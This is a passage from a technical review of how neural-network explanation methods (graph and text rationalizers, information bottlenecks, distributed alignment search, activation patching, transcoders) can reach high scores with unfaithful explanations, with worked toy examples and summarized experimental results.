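- The input graph determines the label.
- The extractor is hard, which means that it marks each node as either relevant or not, with nothing in between.
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- The data have an anchor set.

Then for each of five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN), there is an extractor that returns only the anchor node for the correct class, and a classifier that decodes the class from that node. Together they achieve the lowest possible average loss over the data distribution, including the design's own penalties.

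Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple set of graphs. Each graph has red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no connections. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. The extractor returns the violet node if blue nodes are in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green. Here is what happens on three graphs of ten nodes each.

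| Red nodes | Blue nodes | Explanation | Output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | green node | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | violet node | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | green node | 0 | 0 |

The network is always right, and its explanations never include a red or blue node. The extractor does all the counting, which the explanations need not show. Removing three blue nodes from the second graph and rerunning the whole network confirms that the violet node does not determine the label. Red nodes then outnumber blue nodes three to two, so the extractor switches to green and the output becomes 0, although the violet node is still in the graph.

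SMGNN's loss is the classification loss, plus λ₁ times the share of nodes marked relevant, plus an entropy term like GNNExplainer's that is zero for hard scores. The code has zero classification loss and marks one node in ten, so its total loss is λ₁/10. This is the lowest possible loss, because an explanation must contain at least one node. Returning all the red and blue nodes would give a loss of 8λ₁/10.

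The optimum is not unique. The extractor could return one blue node when blue leads and one red node otherwise, with exactly the same loss. It could also swap green and violet without changing the loss, provided the classifier swaps them too. Two equally accurate networks can therefore give the same explanation for opposite answers.

GSAT instead gives irrelevant nodes a score of r, a value chosen before training. These nodes add nothing to the penalty, while each node with score 1 adds −log r. Marking a single node again gives the minimum. The proof assumes the classifier receives the scores themselves, so it can compare the green node's 1 with the violet node's r. If the classifier received only random draws made with those probabilities, the violet node would sometimes appear as well and make the code less reliable.

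CAL's second classifier does not rule this out. It receives whatever the explanation omits, and training pushes it to give every class the same probability, which is meant to ensure that the remainder contains nothing useful. But a classifier that outputs equal probabilities for every input satisfies this objective perfectly, even when the remainder contains every red and blue node.

Real data can have an anchor set. In a collection of molecules that all contain carbon and hydrogen, one carbon atom could stand for "toxic" and one hydrogen atom for "harmless". In long reviews, a comma could stand for one class and a full stop for the other. In a second theorem, Azzolin and colleagues relax the requirement, so that anchors can be larger subgraphs and no single one has to appear in every graph. This theorem only needs a collection of subgraphs divided into one group per class, with no subgraph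 in two groups, such that every graph contains at least one member of its own class's group. If those subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, encoding the label with them gives a loss at least as low as returning the true explanation.

The comparison uses only the size of the true explanation, so the result also holds for any other standard of what a good explanation is. Under the designs that penalize size, the code's advantage grows with the size of the true explanation. CAL, as analysed in the proof, has no size penalty, so the code and the true explanation score the same.

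Neither theorem covers methods that keep a fixed share of the nodes, such as DIR. But Azzolin and colleagues found that DIR could also pass the label through its choice of nodes when they made the share very small. Both theorems show only that bad optima exist, so training can still settle on a reasonable explanation, as it did for some of the networks they tested.

### The graph information bottleneck

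One might blame these failures on particular loss functions and hope that a more principled objective would avoid them. The graph information bottleneck is a natural candidate. It defines the explanation G′ of a graph G by the minimum of

I(G; G′) − α I(G′; Y),

with a limit on the average size of G′. The first term penalises detail about the graph, the second rewards information about the label, and α sets the balance. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove that for a large class of tasks this objective has a trivial solution, in which G′ conveys the predicted label and tells the reader nothing else about the graph.

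They call these tasks statistically degraded. Each has a function h that assigns every graph G one of the labels, and once h(G) is known, the rest of G gives no further information about the label Y. Every task with a deterministic label qualifies, with h as the labelling rule. A task does not qualify if the distribution of Y given G takes more distinct values than there are labels. For example, let Y equal X1 with probability p and X2 otherwise, where X1 and X2 are independent random bits. The probability that Y is 1 is then 0, p, 1 − p or 1, depending on the bits, and a function with only two values cannot distinguish all these cases.

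To prove the theorem, Huang and colleagues start with any optimal explanation G* and build a replacement. They compute h(G), discard the graph, and draw G′ at random from the explanations that G* gives to graphs with that value of h. The replacement is just as informative about the label, because G* and G′ have the same relationship to h(G), and Y depends on the graph only through h(G). It also reveals no more about the graph:

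I(G; G′) ≤ I(h(G); G′) = I(h(G); G*) ≤ I(G; G*).

Both inequalities hold because processing data cannot add information. The replacement therefore scores at least as well as the original, and since the original was optimal, the replacement is too.

Suppose two classes are equally common, each has four equally common motifs, and every graph contains exactly one motif. Reporting the motif reveals 3 bits about the graph, of which 1 bit is the label, so it scores 3 − α. Reporting only a symbol for the class reveals 1 bit and scores 1 − α. The bottleneck minimizes this score, so it favors the symbol by 2 bits whatever α is. It penalizes the identity of the motif as unnecessary detail, even though someone asking for an explanation wants to know which motif it is.

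The proof has a gap if explanations must be subgraphs of the graph they explain. For instance, mutagenic molecules may contain an NO₂ group or an NH₂ group, so drawing an explanation at random from those of other mutagenic molecules could assign NH₂ to a molecule that contains only NO₂. The objective as written allows this, but no actual explanation method would. Anchor sets fill the gap, because a node that occurs in every graph can always serve as a symbol.

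Huang and colleagues repair the objective by replacing the information term with the cross-entropy between the label Y and f(G′), the original model's output on the explanation. Because f was not trained to decode the symbols, an arbitrary code no longer gets a good score. GNNExplainer already used a similar substitution, but Ying and colleagues justified it as an approximation that made the objective computable, whereas here it removes a failure of the exact objective. However, the score again depends on how f behaves on subgraphs unlike its training data.

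### Rationales for text

Researchers who work on text call the selector–predictor design cooperative rationalization and the selected words the rationale. Yu and colleagues described its failure in 2019, before the proofs above. According to Azzolin and colleagues, Yu's group formalised the problem as rationales that encode the label through trivial patterns, but did not analyse which methods can learn such rationales.

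Text also makes it easy to see how training could arrive at a code that nobody designed. Suppose every film review contains exactly one comma and one full stop, as in a dataset that Azzolin and colleagues built, and half the reviews are positive. Neither mark has any correlation with sentiment. Now suppose that an untrained selector, by accident of its starting weights, picks the comma in 60 per cent of positive reviews and 40 per cent of negative ones, and otherwise picks the full stop. Among the reviews where it picked the comma,

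P(positive | comma selected) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The comma now predicts sentiment in the predictor's training data, although it does not in the reviews themselves. When the predictor sees only a comma, it learns to give the review a 60 per cent chance of being positive, which rewards the selector for choosing commas in positive reviews more often. These adjustments reinforce each other, and the information the choice carries about sentiment can grow from 0.03 bits to a full bit. Cleaning the dataset would not help, because the selector created the correlation.

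In real training, the predictor can learn from words such as "awful" as well as from punctuation from the start. If it learns from the words first, the selector gains little by developing a code, which may be one reason why some networks end up with sensible rationales. But when a review's sentiment depends on several words together, the size penalty favors a code, because selecting a single comma incurs a smaller penalty than selecting all of those words.

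To fix this, Yu and colleagues added a third network, trained to predict the label from the words outside the rationale. They trained the selector to increase this network's error. Azzolin and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues proposed a similar solution in 2024. Unlike CAL's second classifier, the third network is trained to predict accurately, so a constant output does not meet its objective. In the red and blue example, it would find the label by counting the nodes left out of the explanation, so the selector would have to include enough of those nodes to prevent this.

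This pressure discourages omissions, but it has a drawback when several features carry the same information. If x3 equals x1 throughout the data, leaving x3 out of the explanation lets the third network predict the answer from it, so the selector has to include both features even if only x1 matters. The positions of the gaps in the remaining text can also reveal the label. If a selector correctly picks early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones, a third network with access to those positions can predict the sentiment from them.

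## Counterexamples inside the network: matching behaviour with the wrong mechanism

In the previous section's codes, the selector computed the answer and the explanation showed something else. Explanations of a network's internal parts can go wrong in much the same way, because the methods that search for them also train something new, such as a map, a direction or a replacement layer, and score it by the resulting outputs.

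As the two programs for x1 OR NOT x2 showed, comparing outputs on ordinary inputs cannot identify a mechanism. Researchers therefore change a network's internal states while it runs and check whether the output changes as a proposed program predicts. This test is stricter, but the wrong program can still pass it if the trained map between the network's states and the program's variables is flexible enough.

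### Swapping states to test an algorithm

Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. The usual test, the interchange intervention, runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces the states that supposedly hold a variable with those from a run on another input (the source). The network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

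The table shows such swaps applied to those two programs and a third, and omits the idle x3. Each program computes an intermediate value v and then the output. XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ.

| v | Output | Base (0,0), v from (1,0) | Base (1,1), v from (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT x2 | x1 OR v | 1 | 1 |
| x2 AND NOT x1 | NOT v | 1 | 0 |
| x1 XOR x2 | x1 OR NOT v | 0 | 1 |

The programs agree on every ordinary input, but these two swaps are enough to tell them apart.

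Networks rarely keep a variable in a unit of its own, so distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns where to swap. It applies a reversible map φ to a layer's state, swaps some of the new coordinates, inverts the map and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of new swaps on which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy. In the original method, φ is linear, in effect a rotation.

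Consider a network that copies x1 and x2 into two hidden units, h1 and h2, and outputs 1 when h1 − h2 + 1/2 is positive. Swapping h2 reproduces the NOT x2 program for every pair of inputs, and swapping the combination (h1 − h2)/√2 does the same for the x2 AND NOT x1 program. The second result is easy to achieve because that program's only variable is the negation of the output, and the output depends only on h1 − h2. So even linear maps can support two algorithms for one network.

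They do exclude the XOR program. With base (0,0), a swap along a unit direction (v1, v2) changes the score to 1/2 + s(v1h1′ + v2h2′), where s = v1 − v2 and h′ is the source's state. The program must output 0 for the sources (1,0) and (0,1), so sv1 and sv2 must each be at most −1/2, and their sum at most −1. It must output 1 for the source (1,1), so the same sum must also be above −1/2, and no direction satisfies both conditions. Swapping the whole state fails too, because the network then gives the source's output.

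### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without that restriction the test accepts any algorithm that computes the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
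- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
- From each layer, the rest of the network can reach every output, without a tie, if someone sets the state suitably.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, one can choose a reversible map for each layer so that the network passes every swap. The swaps may insert only values that some input produces, possibly after earlier swaps. Researchers use the same restriction in practice.

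The proof in effect builds a lookup table, which the small network can illustrate. We number its four hidden states from 1 to 4 and let φ send state k to the pair (k, k), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate stands for x1 XOR x2, and the second is spare. Swapping the first coordinate from source j into base i gives the pair (j, i), which no input produces when i and j differ. The inverse map can therefore send that pair to any unused hidden state, and we pick one from which the network gives the same output as the XOR program does after the corresponding swap.

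For base (0,0) and source (1,0), the program requires an output of 0. We map this pair to the state (0, 2), where the score is −3/2 and the network outputs 0. There are twelve such pairs and infinitely many unused states for each output, so the table can assign every pair an unused state that gives the required output. The network now matches the XOR program on every swap, although no linear map could align the two.

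The general proof repeats this layer by layer. The inputs are countable, so a single real-valued coordinate can give each state its own number. Networks are continuous, so any state that produces an output without a tie has a region around it that produces the same output, which makes uncountably many states available. The map stores the algorithm's answers, which the network only has to read out.

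The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep different inputs distinct, if their weights are exact real numbers. Layers with ReLU units can fail to do this. A language model with a large vocabulary may also be unable to rank some words first, though earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

### Random networks that pass

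An existence proof does not show whether training would find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training reversible neural networks as maps. They also tried to map networks that cannot do the task, a case the theorem does not cover.

In one task the input is four short vectors, and the network must output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, swap accuracy for the natural algorithms fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, as earlier work had also found. With non-linear maps, swap accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent finding about where the network stores the two equalities disappeared. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

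The other task is indirect object identification. The prompt names two people, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's single variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four Pythia language models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100 per cent swap accuracy. The two smallest models, which had not learned the task, scored somewhat lower after training than before it.

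A network that fails the task can still pass a test of how it does the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, so the random network gives its usual wrong answers. It gives the right ones only when a swap stops the two from cancelling. The correct answers must therefore come from the map, which can extract the names and their order from the hidden state and replace it with a state that produces the desired word.

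Every map failed on a third algorithm in the equality task, which copies the first vector before computing the answer. Swap accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues found that the hidden states did contain the vector, and attributed the failure to the maps' limited capacity. In the names task, a map trained on one set of names failed on test sentences that used other names, even though a map that had found how the network represents word order should not depend on the names.

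### What justifies a limit

Restricting φ makes the test informative again because some algorithms can then fail it, as the XOR program did. A linear map on d units has at most d² parameters and must apply one rule to every pair of inputs, so it cannot store a separate answer for each pair. Sutter and colleagues' results on the largest Pythia model fit this. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, including at the start, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's did.

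But a limit that makes the test harder may still be the wrong one. The usual argument for linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their states. There is some reason to expect this, since most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix and can pick out a direction in a single step. But later layers can also decode more complicated arrangements, and several studies that Sutter and colleagues cite have found such arrangements. Language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map can capture a circle if the analyst lets it swap a whole plane, but not if it can swap only one direction.

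A test that assumes the hypothesis also cannot establish it. Sutter and colleagues say their Pythia results incline them towards linear representations, but they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even the linear map sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task. They advise choosing the limit case by case. Researchers working on probes, small classifiers that read a variable off the hidden states, faced the same question of how powerful the classifier should be and never settled it.

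Two checks require no theory of how networks store information. One can fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network, and disregard the original score if the copy scores as well. One can also test the map on values absent from its training, such as new names. Either check would have exposed the maps in the Pythia experiments, but the x2 AND NOT x1 program in the small network passes both because its variable is the answer. That program is correct, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at the answer.

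### A patch that wakes an idle unit

Linear maps have a counterexample of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study patches along a single direction v of length one. If h is the base's state and h′ the source's, the patched state is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v,

which changes the state only along v. If the output changes as though the network had received the source's value for some variable, it is tempting to conclude that v is where the network keeps that variable.

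Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and multiplies it by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third unit affects the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second is always 0 despite its weight of 2. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x′ = 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
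| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The result in the last row holds for any pair of inputs x and x′. Their states differ by (x′ − x)/√2 along v, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units. Only the second addition affects the output, which it changes by 2 · (x′ − x)/2 = x′ − x, from x to x′. Patching either unit alone would leave the output unchanged, because the first unit has no effect on it and the second has the same value for both inputs.

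Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction "causally disconnected", the second unit's direction "dormant", and the combined effect an "interpretability illusion". No input produces the patched state (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always 0 without patching. As with the half-weight mask on an input, the score depends on how the network behaves under conditions that ordinary data never produce.

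### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the arithmetic and reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS. One of their arguments uses a change of coordinates. If we replace the first two units with the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, they hold x/√2 and −x/√2, and each has an output weight of √2. The network then computes

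x − x + x.

The disputed patch replaces the first x with x′ and leaves the others unchanged. In these coordinates, the direction does hold a copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. A purely linear network gives no reason to treat the original coordinates as the real ones, and Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction in their toy example as artificial.

The reply also criticises their test for illusions, which splits a direction into the part that the output weights ignore and a remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. Wu and colleagues apply this test to (0, 0, 1), which everyone in the dispute regards as a good explanation. Its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so the test wrongly marks the direction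 as suspect. By the same calculation, (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the output to 2.6, so the supposed illusion does better on the test than the good explanation.

These figures depend on using the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patches for directions of length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling the remainder to length one to increase the loss of effect, but in this network it reduces the loss. Both directions leave the same rescaled remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives exactly 5. With only one output, then, either both directions pass the test or the wrong one does better, and we cannot learn from this toy network how well the test works on a real model.

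### The dispute in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, so information can bypass a layer by staying in that total. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on the names task. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and how heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary hidden units, lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

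They used DAS to find a direction that controls the name's position, once in the hidden units of this MLP and once in the residual stream just after it. Their main measure is the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the correct name that a patch removes. At 100 per cent the preference is gone on average, and above that the model favours the wrong name.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
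|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP, the "ignored part" is the set of directions that its output weights map to zero. These weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so this set spans at least three quarters of the dimensions, leaving many disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one. For the residual stream, the ignored part is what the three main name-reading heads don't read.

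The MLP direction behaves like the one in the toy example. Most of its effect disappears when the ignored part of the direction is removed, and all of it disappears when the patch replaces the layer's entire state. In the residual stream, most of the effect survives both checks. There is also no path around the residual stream at that word, since every later layer reads from it. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

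Wu and colleagues reply that there was hardly an illusion to explain, because a method has found nothing if its patch flips only 4 per cent of answers. When they ran DAS themselves, patching flipped about 4 per cent of answers in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They also distrust the log-odds measure, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the measured preference without changing any answer.

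That objection is sound in general but not very strong here. The model's average preference is about 3.5 in log-odds, or roughly 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of the log-odds would cut the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer stays the same. Several components often contribute to one signal, and three with this effect would be enough to change the answer. Still, nobody looking at the swap accuracy alone would have claimed that the MLP stores the name's position.

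Makelov and colleagues found larger effects in a second experiment, on GPT-2 XL. Patching along certain directions from a sentence about the Colosseum made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, removing the ignored part or patching the whole MLP destroyed the effect. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have overfitted, and that the only algorithm it supports is one that returns the source's answer. The x2 AND NOT x1 program has the same weakness, and the experiment cannot rule it out.

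Most of the disagreement is about what a successful patch is supposed to explain. The MLP direction correctly answers which changes to the internal state can steer the output, and finding it is a discovery about the network. But it is spurious as an explanation of how the network produced its answer on an ordinary run. Even if we describe the MLP as holding two copies of the signal that cancel, together they contribute almost nothing to the choice of name. The toy example supports Wu and colleagues because its coordinates are arbitrary, but the GPT-2 case supports Makelov and colleagues because an MLP and the stream that bypasses it are separate parts, and a change of coordinates that made the MLP direction natural would have to mix them.

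The difference matters for editing facts. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, rewrites a fact by slightly changing one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues show that a change along one direction of the MLP's state can often approximate a ROME edit, and that without the ignored part this change almost never raises the probability of the new fact. This may explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit shows that the layer can inject the new answer, which is poor evidence that it stored the old one.

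### Sparse replacements for a layer

Some methods replace part of a network with something easier to read. A transcoder, for example, is a wide layer that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a penalty that keeps most of the transcoder's features at zero. An analyst can trace an output through the few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. On sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an older tool that reconstructs a layer's activations instead of its computation.

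The objective again combines a matching term with a size penalty, and neither term checks whether the replacement computes its output in the same way as the original. Olah (2025), in a note for Anthropic's interpretability team, calls this property mechanistic faithfulness. He compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list, and illustrates it with a toy model.

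A layer with two inputs is enough to show how the penalty can select the wrong mechanism. Suppose the original layer treats its inputs separately:

y1 = 2 max(0, x1 − 1/2), y2 = 2 max(0, x2 − 1/2).

On inputs of 0 and 1 it simply copies them. Now take a replacement with three features,

a = 2 max(0, x1 − x2 − 1/2), b = 2 max(0, x2 − x1 − 1/2), c = 2 max(0, x1 + x2 − 3/2),

and outputs y1 = a + c and y2 = b + c.

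| Input | Output of either layer | Active units, original | Active features, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The outputs are identical on all four inputs, and the replacement is sparser, so it scores better than an exact copy of the original under a penalty on the number of active features. The original network has no detector for "both inputs on", but an analyst relying on the replacement would report one. The outputs differ at (1, 0.75), where the original gives (1, 0.5) and the replacement gives (0.5, 0.5), because y1 depends on x2 in the replacement.

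Olah suggests that "Jacobian matching" might help. This means matching the outputs and also the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each output changes with each input. It would distinguish the replacement from the original here, because at (1, 1) the derivatives of y1 with respect to x1 and x2 are 2 and 0 in the original but 2 and 2 in the replacement. Layers built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so two layers with the same outputs and derivatives at a point inside a linear piece of each also agree on all nearby inputs.

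Matching a layer's derivatives as well as its outputs rules out replacements that match the layer only at the data points, but it still tests only input-output behaviour. Two sorting algorithms that return the same list for every input also have the same derivatives wherever derivatives exist, so this test cannot distinguish them. The stricter standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate values to match too.

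Cross-layer transcoders can more easily miss intermediate steps because their features can read from one layer and write to several later ones. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small Boolean model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits. The post describes one specific failure, with more case studies in preparation, and does not establish how often it occurs in language models.

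Suppose layer 1 turns on p when two inputs are both on, and layer 2 turns on r when p is on. A faithful account needs one feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature in layer 1 that writes p to layer 1 and r to layer 2. The objective would favour this rewrite because it reproduces both layers' outputs exactly with half as many active features. However, the explanation then shows the inputs causing r directly. If someone switches p off between the layers, r turns off in the real network but stays on in the replacement.

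Matching the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs would not reveal the wrong mechanism, because p and r depend on the inputs in the same way in the real network and the replacement. Detecting it would require comparing the derivatives of layer 2's output with respect to layer 2's own input, because r responds to p in the real layer 2, while no feature in the replacement takes p as input.

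## Experiments with planted features, and audits of the measures meant to catch failures

The counterexamples so far prove that a wrong explanation can get the best score on an explanation objective, but not that training will find it. To learn how often training does find one, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer. Some researchers write the rule that generates the labels, so they know which features matter. Others train a network to give a particular wrong explanation, then check whether the standard tests reject that explanation.

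### One pixel and 96 per cent accuracy

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues tested methods that were already a few years old. Their results are now dated, but later papers still use the same synthetic data.

EVAL-X is a separate predictor designed to judge explanations without decoding the selector's choices. It is trained on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. Because these masks are independent of the label, EVAL-X cannot learn to infer the label from which features a mask keeps. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure as the proposed method, REAL-X, but trains the selector and predictor together. A gap between BASE-X and REAL-X therefore points to joint training as the cause.

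A network given the whole image classified 97.8 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5 per cent of that figure.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
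| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A classifier that ignored the pixels and always predicted "1", the most common digit in the test images, would also score 11.4 per cent. BASE-X encoded some digits in its choice of pixels, selecting a few or none for 1 and 7. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation.

EVAL-X has two weaknesses as an evaluator. First, it was trained on masks that keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, so a one-pixel input is unlike its training data, which may account for some of the drop. Jethani and colleagues found similar results when they compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features, but that check is infeasible with 784 pixels. Second, EVAL-X is trained exactly as REAL-X's predictor is, which gives REAL-X an advantage in the last column. Neither weakness undermines the L2X result,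 because the brightness of a single pixel could not identify ten digits 96 per cent of the time.

The same thing happened on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. About half of the 5,600 images showed one. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0 per cent of the time. On the same selections, EVAL-X was right 54.0 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions would be enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This ranking does not test whether the network relied on the selected regions, because radiologists can judge only whether a region is medically informative.

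### The feature that decides the branch

To study control flow features, Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic datasets, each with eleven independent features. The sign of x11 determines which of two formulas sets the probability of the label. In the first dataset, for example, the label depends on the product of x1 and x2 when x11 is negative, and on the squares of x3 to x6 otherwise. So x11 matters for every input, but selecting it is never optimal under the joint objective. The table gives the share of inputs for which each method selected x11.

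| Data | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Dataset 2 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Dataset 3 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

L2X's figures make sense given how many features it could select. It has a fixed limit but no size penalty, so it loses nothing by including x11 when there is room. In the third dataset, both formulas use four features and tuning set the limit at five, so there was always room for one more. In the other two datasets, the limit was four, and one of the formulas needed all four.

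The usual measures of prediction did not reveal the problem. On the first dataset, INVASE's predictor had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) than REAL-X's, at 0.803 versus 0.782. Evaluation with EVAL-X reversed the order, with 0.740 for INVASE and 0.774 for REAL-X.

REAL-X removed the omissions but made more spurious attributions. On the first dataset, 10.7 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE and BASE-X.

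In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues repeated these tests with twenty runs of each method. INVASE missed x11 on about 49 per cent of inputs, near the 50 per cent in their corollary, and L2X missed it on about 42 per cent. REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, never missed it in the median run.

In a further test with correlated features, INVASE missed x11 on 94 per cent of inputs at a correlation of 0.1, but on only 16 per cent at 0.9. The test used one run per dataset at each level of correlation. Checking whether INVASE omits x11 mainly on one side of zero would test the code in their proof more directly.

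INVASE found 90, 83 and 90 per cent of the relevant features in the three datasets. Nearly all of its misses were x11, which the objective rewards it for leaving out. When Ellinson and colleagues added x11 to its selections by hand, all three figures rose to at least 99.8 per cent.

### How far the setup decides the score

Two groups tested L2X on the first of these datasets, both with 10,000 training examples and four slots. Jethani and colleagues report that it found 78.5 per cent of the relevant features, while Ellinson and colleagues report 36 per cent. The data and the method were the same, so the difference must come from how each group trained L2X.

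Tuning matters just as much. Ellinson and colleagues added 89 noise features to a task in which only x1 and x2 matter, and chose INVASE's size penalty in the usual way, by how well the model predicted. INVASE's F1 score was 0. (F1 combines the share of relevant features selected with the share of selected features that are relevant, and 100 is perfect.) With half that penalty, it scored 100. Someone who didn't already know which features were relevant would have had no reason to prefer the smaller penalty.

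Correlated features can lead even methods that resist codes to select irrelevant features. Ellinson and colleagues took real records of credit card customers, in which one month's bill closely tracks the next, and generated labels from the same formulas, with age as the switch. In the switch tasks, 3 to 4 per cent of the features that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant when the features were independent, compared with 28 to 39 per cent on the credit data. For INVASE and REAL-X, the share on the credit data was also at least 28 per cent.

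Some of the explanations counted as errors may be faithful to the predictor. If a trained predictor used March's bill instead of April's, a faithful explanation would name March, but the test would count it as wrong because the formula contains April's bill.

### A network trained to be biased

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing the network and checking whether the explanations changed with it. Few later tests have used this idea as directly.

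They first measured consistency, or whether repeated runs of GNNExplainer return the same edges. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic graph in which small grids hang from a tree, the average distance between the edges from different runs was 4.39. Adding their alignment term, which rewards similar embeddings, reduced it to 2.13. The explanations became more stable but not necessarily more accurate, since a method that returned the same wrong edges every time would have a distance of zero.

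Another test uses MixMotif, a dataset in which each graph consists of a small motif attached to a larger base, and the label depends on the motif. In the unbiased version, the base does not help predict the label. In the biased version, certain motifs tend to appear with certain bases, so a network can classify graphs well by recognising the base instead of the motif. Zhao and colleagues generated explanations with PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for many graphs, and measured how closely the explanations agreed with the motif.

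| Explainer | Agreement with the motif, unbiased | Agreement with the motif, biased |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| PGExplainer with alignment | 0.795 | 0.266 |

The fall from 0.795 to 0.266 is a good result here, though it would normally look like a failure. A network that has learned to recognise bases is not using the motif, so a faithful explanation should point elsewhere. Plain PGExplainer pointed to the motif slightly more often for the network that was less likely to rely on it, which suggests that it was finding whatever subgraph gave the label rather than what the network used.

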